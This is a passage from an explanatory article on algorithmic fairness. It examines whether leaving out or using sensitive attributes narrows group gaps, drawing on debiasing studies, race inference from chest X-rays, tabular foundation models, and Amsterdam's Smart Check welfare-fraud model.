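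The penalty compares average scores, so it can be zero even when the classifier selects the groups at different rates. If every woman scores 0.6, while half the men score 0.9 and half score 0.3, both groups average 0.6 and the penalty is zero. But a cut-off of 0.5 selects all of the women and half of the men.

A developer can also change the training data. A method called massaging first trains an ordinary model to score people. It then switches some recorded outcomes from negative to positive in the disadvantaged group, starting with the highest scorers, and from positive to negative in the other group, starting with the lowest scorers. A second model learns from the altered records without the group column. Reweighting the records, as Amsterdam did for its welfare-fraud model, works on the same principle.

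### Training against an adversary

Adversarial debiasing uses two neural networks. Minatel, Parmezan and colleagues, in *Assessing the Role of Sensitive Attributes in Adversarial Debiasing*, describe how they interact:

1. The predictor computes a score from a person's inputs.
2. The adversary receives only that score and predicts the person's group from it.
3. Training adjusts the adversary to predict the group better. It adjusts the predictor to predict the outcome better and, at the same time, to make the adversary's predictions worse.

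If even a good adversary can't predict the group from the scores better than by guessing, the scores carry no information about the group, so any cut-off selects both groups at the same rate. To equalize error rates instead, the adversary also receives the true outcome. The scores then help it only if they differ between groups among people with the same outcome. The finished system uses only the predictor.

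### Averaging the attribute out

*Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) proposes a method that stops the other inputs from acting as proxies for the sensitive attribute, rather than trying to equalise results.

In the earlier loan example, the chance of repaying was 80 + 2 × (years of experience) + 4 for a woman, and leaving out gender cut the weight on experience from 2 to 1.6. The method has two steps:

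1. Fit the model with gender as an input. This recovers the weights of 2 for experience and 4 for being a woman.
2. At prediction, give everyone the average value of gender. Women are 20% of borrowers, so everyone gets 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 points.

The finished score is 80.8 + 2 × (years of experience) for both men and women. Pope and Sydnor tested the approach on data from an American system for profiling unemployed workers. They report that it removes proxy effects and predicts more accurately than dropping the suspect inputs. Step 1 can also test whether an input is a proxy. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) treats a shift in an input's weight when the attribute is added to the model, like the one from 1.6 to 2, as direct evidence that it is.

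For a model of any shape, let M be the share of men in the whole population:

averaged-out score = M × p(x, men) + (1 − M) × p(x, women)

The best unaware score has the same form, but it weights the two chances by m(x), the share of men among people with those inputs. Averaging out replaces m(x) with a constant, so the score no longer depends on how strongly a person's inputs suggest that they are a man. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) gives the same rule for insurance premiums, and adds that the averaged-out and unaware prices are equal when expected losses don't depend on the attribute once the other inputs are known.

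Averaging out can widen a gap. In the loan example, men and women repay equally often, but compared with the model trained without gender, averaging out lowers women's average score from 87.4 to 86.8 and raises men's from 90.6 to 90.8. Women repay more often than men with the same inputs. The model trained without gender partly reflects this through its lower weight on experience, and averaging out removes that adjustment. The method raises a group's scores when its members are less likely to have a good outcome than other people with the same inputs.

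In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, Yang and Dobbie (2020) tested this kind of race-neutral model on New York City's pretrial system. According to Chicago Policy Review's *The Dubious Nature of “Race Blind” Predictive Algorithms in the Courtroom*, their models could reduce the number of Black defendants wrongly detained before trial.

### Hair length and hiring

Lipton and colleagues tested using the attribute only in training on 2,000 simulated job candidates, half of them women. Past employers had hired based only on experience, and a candidate with a little over ten years had an even chance of being hired. Women averaged 5 years of experience and men 11, so employers had hired far more men. Women also had longer hair, averaging about 17 cm compared with 8 cm for men, but hair length had not affected hiring.

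A classifier trained without any constraint did not use hair and matched past decisions for 96% of the test candidates. Its hiring rate for women was 26% of its rate for men. Adding a train-only constraint developed by Zafar and colleagues, which limits the link between gender and the model's score, raised women's hiring rate to 105% of men's and lowered accuracy to 74%.

The constraint led the classifier to give weight to hair length. The average man has 6 more years of experience than the average woman, and her hair is about 9.7 cm longer than his. If a candidate's score is experience plus a weight times hair length, the average scores are equal when each centimetre counts for about 0.62 years. A man with 6 years of experience and 20 cm hair then scores 18.4, while a woman with 12 years and 5 cm hair scores 15.1. Similarly, in the experiment, several women with more than 12 years of experience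 lost their places because their hair was short, and several men gained places because theirs was long.

Because a real hiring model is unlikely to use hair length, Lipton and colleagues repeated the test on about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had almost equal admission rates. To simulate past discrimination, the researchers changed a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections. The other inputs, such as country of origin and research interests, predicted gender poorly, with an AUROC of only 0.59.

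Under the constraint, 43 applicants lost admission, including five women whose other inputs resembled men's. Many of the newly admitted applicants were men whose inputs resembled women's. Women's admission rate rose from 71.4% to 77.6% of men's, the highest ratio the method could reach on these data.

### Why separate thresholds lose less accuracy

Lipton and colleagues prefer to use gender openly, with a different threshold for each group. Their proof holds the selection rate for each group fixed. If a university admits 30% of women, the most accurate choice is the 30% most likely to meet the standard, which means one threshold for all women. The same is true for men. A rule that doesn't use gender at prediction but admits the same shares must either choose the same people or replace some of them with people less likely to meet the standard, so it can be at most as accurate as separate thresholds.

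As in the example of the 500 women, reversing a prediction lowers accuracy by |2p − 1| on average, so the loss is smallest when the person's chance p is close to one half. Separate thresholds reverse the predictions in each group for which p is closest to one half. An unaware rule often has to reverse predictions for which p is further from one half, because it has no access to group membership.

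A short calculation shows what an unaware rule does instead. Suppose the developer maximises accuracy minus μ × (men's selection rate − women's selection rate). Selecting everyone with inputs x then pays off if

2p(x) − 1 > μ × [m(x)/M − w(x)/W]

where m(x) and w(x) are the shares of men and women among people with those inputs, and M and W are the shares overall. Let M and W be one half and μ be 0.1. If the rule knows each person's sex, m(x) is 1 or 0, and the thresholds are 60% for men and 40% for women. If it does not, people whose inputs are 75% male face a threshold of 55%, and people whose inputs are 25% male face 45%. A woman with a typically male record and a 50% chance is rejected, and a man with a typically female record and the same chance is accepted.

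*Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) derives the same structure for a broader set of fairness criteria. The best fair classifier depends on the probability that a person belongs to the group, which has to be inferred unless the attribute is available, in which case it is 0 or 1.

If the other inputs barely predict gender, m(x) is close to M for everyone and the constraint can do little. This probably contributed to the 77.6% limit in the admissions data, although Lipton and colleagues mention only the method's approximations. Separate thresholds reached only slightly more, 78.3%, at the same accuracy, but could reach nearly 100% by losing less than one more point of accuracy.

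The researchers then compared the two approaches on five public datasets. The ratio below is the protected group's selection rate divided by the other group's, so 100% means the two rates are equal. The protected group is women in the income and credit data and married people in the other three datasets.

| Data | Accuracy, no constraint | Accuracy, train-only constraint | Ratio, no constraint | Ratio, train-only constraint | Ratio, separate thresholds |
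|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 85% | 85% | 31% | 29% | 53% |
| Marketing | 89% | 89% | 82% | 102% | 100% |
| Credit default | 82% | 74% | 88% | 85% | 100% |
| Employees leaving | 87% | 86% | 65% | 69% | 100% |
| Customers leaving | 80% | 79% | 49% | 84% | 100% |

The researchers set the thresholds so that accuracy matched the train-only model's. On the income and credit data, the train-only constraint left the ratio slightly worse than no constraint at all, and on the credit data it also lowered accuracy by eight points. These failures come partly from one method's approximations. The theorem is more general, but it assumes that the developer knows everyone's true chances, and estimates for small groups can be poor. It covers equal selection rates and equal false positive rates, and the researchers say their results do not directly extend to some other criteria, such as equal false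 negative rates.

With separate thresholds, a developer can also guarantee that nobody in the disadvantaged group loses a positive prediction. The train-only model in the hiring test had no such safeguard. A later section covers whether an employer or university may legally use separate thresholds.

### Group membership inside constrained networks

If the other inputs determine the group exactly, a flexible enough model can infer the group and apply separate thresholds without receiving the attribute. Lipton and colleagues made this point theoretically, and Lohaus and colleagues looked for the effect in neural networks trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling", "young" and "male".

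The researchers trained each network to predict one label, with a penalty for selecting the groups defined by a second label at different rates. They tried 12 penalty strengths for each of 72 label pairs. They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier to predict the group from the network's last layer, the internal numbers it uses to compute its score.

The group became easier to recover as the penalty grew stronger in 71 of the 72 pairs, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. For networks predicting "attractive" with a penalty for differences by gender, accuracy in recovering gender rose by about eight points, to 98%. The penalty rewards a network for raising one group's scores and lowering the other's, which it can do only by distinguishing the groups.

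A network might encode gender without using it, so Lohaus and colleagues also tested whether gender affected the decisions. They trained a second network with two outputs, one for attractiveness and one for gender. A weighted sum of the two reproduced the penalised network's decisions about as well as a retrained copy of that network did. When they replaced each person's gender output with the typical value for the other gender, up to 30% of decisions changed for the most strongly penalised networks, compared with about 7% after retraining with a different random start.

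The evidence was weaker where the penalty narrowed the selection gap less. For "smiling", the penalty narrowed the gap only from 15 points to 10, and swapping the gender output changed few decisions. Retraining a network also changes some of its decisions, so the method can show that gender affected many decisions without proving that it decided any one person's result.

Photographs usually show gender plainly, so using gender only in training is almost as accurate as using separate thresholds. When the selection gap on "attractive" was cut by at least 80%, the two-output network was 77.0% accurate and separate thresholds 77.2%. In the admissions data, where the other inputs barely indicated gender, the train-only method did much worse than separate thresholds. A train-only model therefore does best when it can infer the withheld attribute from the other inputs.

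### Adding sex or age to adversarial debiasing

Lohaus and colleagues expect methods that hide the group from an adversary to behave differently, at least in the final layer, and usually to lose more accuracy. Minatel and colleagues tested whether one such method, adversarial debiasing, works better when the predictor also receives the attribute as an input. They ran both versions on 23 datasets, varying the length of training to get 20 classifiers for each version. The adversary used the attribute in both, so the version whose predictor doesn't receive it uses the attribute only in training.

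Across all the datasets, the version that used the attribute only in training did better. Its macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that counts the rarer and more common outcomes equally, averaged 0.89, compared with 0.81 for the version with the attribute as an input. Its ratio of the groups' selection rates, which is 1 when the rates are equal, averaged 0.71, compared with 0.57.

Only three of the datasets concern the diagnosis or treatment of patients, and their results conflict. Each cell gives the figure without the attribute as an input, followed by the figure with it.

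| Data | Attribute | People | Macro F1 | Selection ratio | True positive ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | sex | 45,715 | 0.986 / 0.992 | 0.77 / 0.62 | 0.67 / 0.54 |
| Heart disease | age | 383 | 0.889 / 0.875 | 0.66 / 0.74 | 0.86 / 0.85 |
| Arrhythmia | sex | 452 | 0.888 / 0.897 | 0.60 / 0.64 | 0.77 / 0.84 |

The true positive ratio compares, between groups, the share of people with a positive outcome whom the model correctly identifies. Adding sex made the diabetes model less equal and the arrhythmia model more equal. Adding age to the heart model brought the selection rates closer together but barely changed the true positive rates. The two smaller datasets have fewer than 500 people each, and Minatel and colleagues call the health results inconclusive.

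Nine of the 23 datasets come from one survey of 1,885 people about different drugs, so the overall average also rests on less evidence than 23 independent datasets would provide. In the alcohol dataset, adding ethnicity as an input cut macro F1 from 0.96 to 0.43. The added information itself cannot explain this drop, because a predictor can always give an extra column a weight of zero. Unstable training is more likely, since the researchers kept the software's default settings for everything except the length of training. The results support leaving the attribute out of this algorithm as people commonly run it, but they are weaker evidence about the design in general.

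### Predicting the attribute on purpose

Oneto, Donini and colleagues (2018), in *Taking Advantage of Multitask Learning for Fair Classification*, defend using the sensitive attribute only in training, with a method that explicitly reconstructs it at prediction. They train a model to predict a person's group from the other inputs, fit one classifier per group, and use the predicted group to choose between the classifiers. Two people with the same inputs still get the same prediction, whatever their actual group. Where the inputs reveal little about the group, the choice between classifiers becomes close to random, which they argue also helps fairness.

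The method uses multitask learning to avoid overfitting on small groups. It trains a shared model together with the group models and pulls them all towards one another. The table shows results for gender on the UCI Adult income data. Accuracy is the average of the two sexes' accuracies, and the gap is the average of the differences between the sexes in the two error rates. The constraint limits both differences during training.

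| Model | Accuracy, no constraint | Gap (points) | Accuracy, with constraint | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, gender not an input | 83.6% | 13 | 82.0% | 6 |
| Shared, gender as an input | 84.1% | 13 | 82.6% | 4 |
| One per sex, fitted separately | 74.6% | 17 | 69.8% | 8 |
| One per sex, multitask, recorded gender | 90.2% | 14 | 88.5% | 4 |
| One per sex, multitask, predicted gender | 89.3% | 9 | 87.6% | 1 |

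(The paper's key swaps the labels for recorded and predicted gender, but its abstract and the accuracies fit the order shown here.) The constraint narrowed the gap in every design, by far more than adding or removing gender did. Even the shared model without gender as an input used gender in training, because the loss gives both sexes equal weight. Designs that used predicted gender were about one point less accurate than those that used recorded gender, and had smaller gaps. The researchers write that separate models without multitask learning beat a shared model, but in their table the shared model did better.

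The model predicted gender correctly for about 88% of people, so roughly one person in eight got the classifier fitted mainly to the other sex. Hair length causes the same problem when it is used as a proxy for gender. Kelley and colleagues' lender also had this problem when it predicted applicants' gender. The averages in the table do not show how people fared when their gender was predicted wrongly.

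More recent methods also estimate the group. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* estimates the joint probability of group and outcome from the other inputs, then builds its fair classifier from those estimates. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) objects to using inferred groups for decisions about individuals, because this assigns sensitive labels to people who never disclosed them, and some of those labels are wrong. Rules on sensitive data may also forbid the inference even when it is accurate. The paper would allow inferred groups where an organisation already lawfully holds the attribute or is auditing its own system. For decisions about individuals, it recommends using the true attribute, obtained with the person's consent.

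## Chest X-rays and prompted models: attributes the model can infer

The face-recognition networks in the previous section used gender in their decisions although it was not one of their inputs. Networks can also infer a patient's race from chest X-rays in which radiologists see no sign of it, so leaving race out of an X-ray classifier's inputs does not prevent the classifier from inferring it. Newer models that classify people from examples in a prompt can infer attributes too, and one identified gender with 100% accuracy from records that researchers had altered to hide it.

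### Reading race from an X-ray

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from three large collections of chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford and one from Emory University. On new patients from the same collection, the networks reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, where guessing would score 0.5. On patients from a different collection, they reached 0.91 to 0.98. Networks also recognised race from chest CT scans (0.87 to 0.96) and mammograms (0.81).

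The researchers looked for an ordinary explanation, such as differences in body build or in how common diseases are, and did not find one.

| Information available to the model | AUROC for race |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.97–0.99 |
| Body-mass index | 0.55 at most |
| Recorded diagnoses | 0.61 at most |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build | 0.65 at most |
| Chest X-ray with the bright areas, mainly bone, clipped (Black patients) | 0.95–0.96 |

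In most cases, the networks recognised race almost as well from one ninth of the image. They even recognised it in X-rays filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. When Gichoya and colleagues trained a network on data in which every group had the same pattern of disease, its AUROC was lower, at 0.75, so disease may contribute more than the recorded diagnoses suggest. They conclude that removing race from medical images may be impossible and recommend measuring every model's performance by race, sex and age instead.

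*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared three radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience, with a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. The radiologists labelled the sex, age and race of patients in 480 chest X-rays. Predictions of these attributes from the model's internal representations were more accurate than the radiologists' labels.

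A network can contain information about race even if nobody trained it to predict race, just as the face-photograph networks did with gender. In *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025), a simple classifier predicted race with an AUROC of 0.77 and sex with an AUROC of 0.93 from the internal numbers of a network built for diagnosis. The diagnostic network's AUPRC, which measures how well it finds sick patients without false alarms, also differed by 8.7 points between racial groups. But AUPRC depends on how common a disease is, and disease rates differed between the groups, so some of this gap would exist even if the network ranked patients equally well in each group.

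### Adding, predicting or suppressing race

If a network can infer race, a developer could let it do so, give it race as an input, or try to remove information about race. Belhadj, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Positive-Sum Fairness*, compared four versions of one network on MIMIC-CXR, using about 238,000 images for training and 3,403 for testing. They measured AUROC for four findings and calculated the gap between the highest and lowest AUROC among five racial groups.

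| Model | Use of race | Result compared with M1 |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | none | – |
| M2 | input alongside the image | higher AUROC, wider gap |
| M3 | the network also learns to predict race | lower AUROC except for pneumonia, no consistent change in the gap |
| M4 | the network learns to hide race | narrower gap for lung lesions and consolidation, similar gap for pneumonia and pleural effusion |

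M3 and M4 use race only in training. M3 adds a branch that predicts race and trains on its error along with the diagnosis error, so the shared part of the network learns features that help with both tasks. M4 has the same branch but uses adversarial training, reversing the training signal from the branch to the shared part, which then learns to make race harder to predict.

Belhadj and colleagues argue that a wider gap is acceptable if no group's performance falls, a standard they call positive-sum fairness. It is close to the rationality condition that Suriyakumar and colleagues used for clinical models. For lung lesions, M2 met the standard because AUROC rose in every racial group, even though the gap widened. M4 narrowed the gap but left at least one group worse off than M1. Belhadj and colleagues acknowledge that their standard can favour large groups, and that a model can meet it without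 performing equally well for every group.

The paper charts the change for the least-improved group, not the results for each race. Its gap estimates are also imprecise because it includes any group with at least five patients with a finding and five without. If a group has five patients with a finding and 100 without, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.13.

If the image already reveals race, an ideal classifier gains nothing from a race column, so M2's advantage over M1 must come from limited training or from chance. With limited training, a recorded category may be easier to use than a faint pattern spread across an image.

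The advantage did not appear in a more recent comparison. *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (Sun, Li and Sun, 2026) tested several designs on 34,809 CheXpert images, dividing patients into eight groups by sex, age (under 60, or 60 and over) and ethnicity (White or non-White). The table averages results across four tasks: recognising an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, or no abnormality. The equalized-odds gap measures how much the groups' error rates differ.

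| Use of age, sex and ethnicity | Method | AUROC | Equalized-odds gap (points) | AUROC gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | plain network | 83.8% | 15.4 | 6.0 |
| Used at prediction | FairAdaBN | 82.0% | 14.1 | 6.0 |
| Used at prediction | FairREAD | 82.1% | 19.4 | 6.5 |
| Also predicted in training | part of the new method | 82.2% | 16.7 | 5.3 |
| Suppressed in training | DANN | 81.8% | 15.7 | 5.6 |
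| Predicted and separated in training | full new method | 83.4% | 10.9 | 5.0 |

Of the two methods that gave the model the attributes, one slightly narrowed the gap in error rates and the other widened it by four points. Both lowered AUROC. DANN, an adversarial method like M4, barely changed the error-rate gap, probably because it removed little information about the attributes from the network. A classifier trained on the network's internal representations still identified sex for 86% of patients, the same as for the plain network.

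Sun and colleagues' method gives the network one branch for disease and another for demographics, and penalises correlations between the two. It also makes the network represent patients from different groups more similarly when they share a diagnosis, especially if their disease looks alike. The hospital uses only the disease branch for prediction. The method cut the error-rate gap by 4.5 points, although sex was still identifiable for 82.5% of patients. The paper does not report accuracy for each group or margins of error for the gaps, so the gap may have narrowed because the worst-served group gained or the best-served group lost, and chance may have contributed.

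### Does suppression hold up at other hospitals?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, varying the diagnosis, the sensitive attribute, the training method and its settings. For each network, they measured the gap between groups in the error most likely to leave a sick patient untreated, which is a false negative for a disease and a false positive for "no finding".

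Suppressing the attribute often narrowed group gaps on new patients from the same hospital. Standard networks trained to detect an enlarged heart had a gap of about 20 points in false negative rate between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Adversarial training closed this gap while keeping AUROC similar. Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly also tended to have wider gaps between its groups.

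The researchers then tested the networks on five other collections of X-rays. For 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, they checked whether networks with small gaps in Boston also had small gaps elsewhere. The relationship was negative in five combinations and weak in three. In a separate example, a network trained on CheXpert to recognise healthy patients had almost no gap between men and women on CheXpert. On the Boston data, its false positive rate was 3.9 points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men, which opened a gap.

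Even so, adversarial suppression had the smallest average gap on outside data of the methods tested. For use elsewhere, choosing the network that encoded the attribute least also worked better than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. For race, this evidence comes from only one outside collection, because only two of the six, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, record it.

An invented example shows how suppression can help elsewhere and do harm at home. Suppose that at the first hospital 30% of older patients and 10% of younger ones have a disease, and the two groups are the same size. A shadow on the X-ray is four times as likely in patients with the disease as in those without. A network that can infer age from the image learns to multiply each group's odds by four:

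older patients: 30/70 × 4 = 1.71, a 63% chance

younger patients: 10/90 × 4 = 0.44, a 31% chance

A network that cannot infer age gives everyone with the shadow a 50% chance of disease. At the first hospital, that is too low for older patients and too high for younger ones. At a second hospital, where 20% of each group has the disease, 50% is correct and the age-aware scores are wrong for both groups. In line with this, Yang and colleagues also found that, for the "no finding" label, the networks with the smallest gaps in error rates at the original hospital tended to have the widest gaps in calibration.

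Two studies from 2026 give reason to doubt that the amount of demographic information in a network predicts its gaps. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (Gupta, Stanley and De Sousa Ribeiro, 2026) compared ways of adapting a frozen X-ray model. The layers that encoded race most weakly produced the widest gaps, and overall there was no consistent relationship between how strongly layers encoded race and how wide the gaps were.

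In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) took each number in the last layer of six frozen models and subtracted the part that a linear formula could predict from race. They then refitted the diagnostic classifiers for ten findings. The average AUROC gap between the best-served and worst-served of four racial groups went from 0.071 to 0.070. They conclude that the gap reflects differences in how findings appear and how common they are in each group, along with imprecise estimates for small groups.

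However, this test would miss one kind of reliance on race. The linear formula gives everyone in a racial group the same value, so subtracting it shifts all of the group's scores equally. This does not change the order of patients within the group, which is all that the group's AUROC measures. Only the refitting can change that order. But a shift can move patients across a cut-off and change the false negative and false positive rates, which Yang and colleagues measured, so the two studies can both be right. The removal was also incomplete, since a more flexible classifier could still recover race from the altered numbers with an AUROC of 0.91.

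### Losing a useful signal

Kim and colleagues also removed the signals of heart failure and atrial fibrillation, two heart conditions whose frequency varies by race in their data. The race gap widened from 0.071 to 0.079. They attribute this to the classifier losing information it needed for its diagnoses, which hurt some groups more than others.

Adversarial training can cause a similar loss when a disease is more common in one group. At the first hospital in the example above, a perfect classifier would flag 30% of older patients and 10% of younger ones, so its output would reveal something about age. To hide age from an adversary that sees only the output, the classifier must flag both groups at the same rate. It then has to miss sick older patients, wrongly flag healthy younger ones, or both, and the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points.

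A developer can avoid this conflict by removing the link with the attribute separately for patients with and without the disease. Sun and colleagues do this for one of their penalties, which may partly explain why their method narrowed the gap when DANN did not.

Another approach uses correlated information instead of removing it. In *Unbiased Model Prediction Without Using Protected Attribute Information*, Majumdar, Mittal and colleagues (2026) trained networks to label face photographs, for example as attractive or not, without data on gender or age. They first find the other labels, such as "big nose", across which a plain network's accuracy varies most. They then train a new network to keep every combination of these labels and the target label distinct (eight combinations with two extra labels). They report significantly less bias by gender and age on two collections of photographs.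 The method depends on the chosen labels being related to the protected attribute, which a developer without data on that attribute cannot check.

### Models that classify from examples

Tabular foundation models learn from records differently from the classifiers described so far. According to *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (2026), developers train one such model, TabPFN, once on millions of artificial tables. A user then gives it labelled records from a real dataset and some new cases, and it predicts the outcomes of the new cases without further training. This is called in-context learning, and language models can do it too. Withholding a sensitive attribute from such a model means leaving the attribute out of the records in its prompt.

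Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji (2025), in *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models*, tested whether a stricter form of removal would reduce gaps. They ran TabPFN and two similar models on eight datasets. The sensitive attribute was gender in six, race in one and age in one. Their "correlation remover" drops the attribute and adjusts every other input so that its average no longer differs between groups:

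new value = old value − w × (s − average of s)

Here s is 1 for men and 0 for women, and w is the difference between the two groups' averages for that input. The table gives results for TabPFN on five of the datasets. Its last method, explained below, uses only examples whose group is uncertain.

| Data and attribute | Selection gap: plain | Correlation removed | Uncertain examples | False negative gap: plain | Correlation removed | Uncertain examples |
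|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, gender | 14.2 | 26.8 | 8.9 | 5.5 | 27.4 | 3.3 |
| Moving house, gender | 2.3 | 6.3 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| German credit, age | 5.1 | 11.8 | 4.7 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 5.2 |
| Public health insurance, gender | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 7.8 |
| Attractiveness labels (CelebA), gender | 14.5 | 13.2 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 9.0 | 3.5 |

Removing the correlations widened the selection gap by about three points or more in four of the eight datasets and changed it by less than 1.5 points in the others. The gap grew most in the income data, nearly doubling among 22,268 people from Alabama. Overall accuracy there rose from 80.8% to 81.4%. The paper does not report accuracy for each group.

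Kenfack and colleagues explain the increase by having the models predict gender instead of income. TabPFN predicted gender correctly for 77% of people from the original inputs and for 100% from inputs adjusted by the correlation remover. The adjustment depends on gender, so the adjusted inputs reveal it.

For example, suppose that half the people are men, that everyone reports whole hours of work, and that men work 5.4 hours a week more than women on average. The correlation remover subtracts 2.7 from each man's hours and adds 2.7 to each woman's. The averages are now equal, but every man's figure ends in .3 and every woman's in .7. A linear model cannot use this pattern to infer sex, but a more flexible one can.

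The paper does not state whether the plain version had the gender column. The results suggest it did not, since a model that already had gender would have gained nothing from reconstructing it. If so, the correlation remover let a model that could already infer gender fairly well recover it exactly, and the selection gap grew for the same reason it did when Höltgen and Oliver added sex to their income models.

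As in the loan examples, knowing the group can widen or narrow a gap, including when the model infers the group. TabPFN also recovered gender perfectly in the CelebA data, which consist of written labels, not images, but both gaps narrowed there.

When the researchers adjusted the examples but not the new cases, TabPFN predicted gender in the income data with only 54% accuracy, and the gaps were narrower than in the plain version. They recommend this variant for anyone using correlation removal with such models.

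Their own method, whose results are in the table's "uncertain examples" columns, uses the attribute only to choose the examples. It trains a second model to predict the attribute from the other inputs, then keeps only the people for whom both groups remain plausible at a 95% confidence level. The prompt therefore contains few clear links between group and outcome. On income, this reduced the selection gap from 14.2 to 8.9 points and accuracy by 0.6 points. On public health insurance, accuracy fell by 3.1 points and the false negative gap widened, perhaps because the method discards many useful examples.

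Another option is to build fairness into the model before anyone uses it, as *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) proposes. A user could then get fairer predictions without altering the examples.

### Language models

Kenfack and colleagues also compare their method with results from language models on UCI Adult, the older income dataset. Researchers first turn each row of the table into text for the language models.

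| Model | Examples in the prompt | Accuracy | Selection gap (points) | False negative gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | chosen at random | 85.7% | 17.0 | 8.8 |
| TabPFN | only people of uncertain gender | 82.1% | 5.5 | 3.9 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | standard | 76.0% | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | chosen to reduce bias | 75.7% | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | chosen with attention to group | 77.9% | 6.6 | 10.9 |

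This is weak evidence about language models in general. Both models date from 2023 and are far behind current ones. Their accuracy is also close to the roughly 76% you would get on the full dataset by predicting that nobody earns over $50,000.

The comparison changes which examples the models see, not whether the prompt states the person's gender, so it cannot show whether withholding gender would narrow or widen the gaps. It also does not cover race or immigration status. Testing the effect of withholding an attribute would require running the same cases with and without it and comparing the errors in each group. Deleting one word would probably not hide the attribute from a capable model, because a written description can reveal gender through a first name, or immigration status through a work history.

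## Migration background in Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model: bias that changed direction

From 2019 to 2023 the city of Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. Its developers left out nationality, gender and age, but an application can reveal a person's background without stating their nationality. The first version wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants and men more often than other applicants. The city then reweighted the training data, which closed the nationality gap in testing. But when the model scored live applications, it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often.

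The city gave its code and documents to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom. Privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so its staff ran Lighthouse's tests and returned totals for each group. Lighthouse published the results in 2025 with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Lighthouse saw no sign that the city had altered the numbers, but the city could not reproduce its own split of the records into training and test data.

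### What the model predicted

In Amsterdam, a caseworker checks each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025, reprinted from MIT Technology Review). The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's screening so that investigators would examine fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It also hoped to keep people out of debt, since applicants have to repay any excess benefits, as Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains.

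The model predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy". It was an explainable boosting machine with 15 inputs. This type of model learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results, so developers can see how much each input contributed to a score. *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the model in the Algorithm Register, lists information on home address, housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. The developers avoided likely proxies for ethnic background, such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

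The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations. Caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate, and the city admitted that its labels were open to interpretation. More than half of the investigations were labeled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of benefit recipients.

### The first results

In 2022 the city tested the model on applications from the previous year. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch applicants, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

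These comparisons use the city's chosen measure, the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by everyone in that group. The city reasoned that the main harm was an unfounded investigation and that groups should bear it equally. The table gives the original model's results by nationality. Lighthouse published the first four rows, and the other three are calculated from them.

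| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Base rate | 47% | 60% |
| False negative rate | 56% | 41% |
| Accuracy | 60% | 58% |

The accuracy gap between the groups was only 2 points, although both error rates differed by about 15 points or more. Accuracy was also low. Flagging every non-Dutch applicant would have been right 60% of the time, slightly more often than the model was. As with the weaker depression detectors, small changes to such a model can easily change which applicants it misclassifies.

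The false positive share also understates the difference for people who had done nothing wrong. A Dutch applicant with a sound application had a 26% chance of a flag, and a non-Dutch applicant had a 44% chance. The two measures are related by

false positive share = (1 − b) × (false positive rate)

where b is the group's base rate. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch share to 13.7%, the false positive rate would still have been 34% for non-Dutch applicants, because fewer of their applications were sound.

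The city ran the same check on its caseworkers and found the opposite pattern. The caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

The caseworkers' bias may have caused the model's bias. If men and women make errors equally often but caseworkers investigate women on weaker grounds, they might open 100 cases on men and 150 on women and find 60 errors in each group. The records would show errors for 60% of the men investigated but only 40% of the women, so a model trained on them would learn that applications resembling men's are riskier. The same could have happened with nationality. The published results fit this explanation but do not test it.

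### Reweighting the training data

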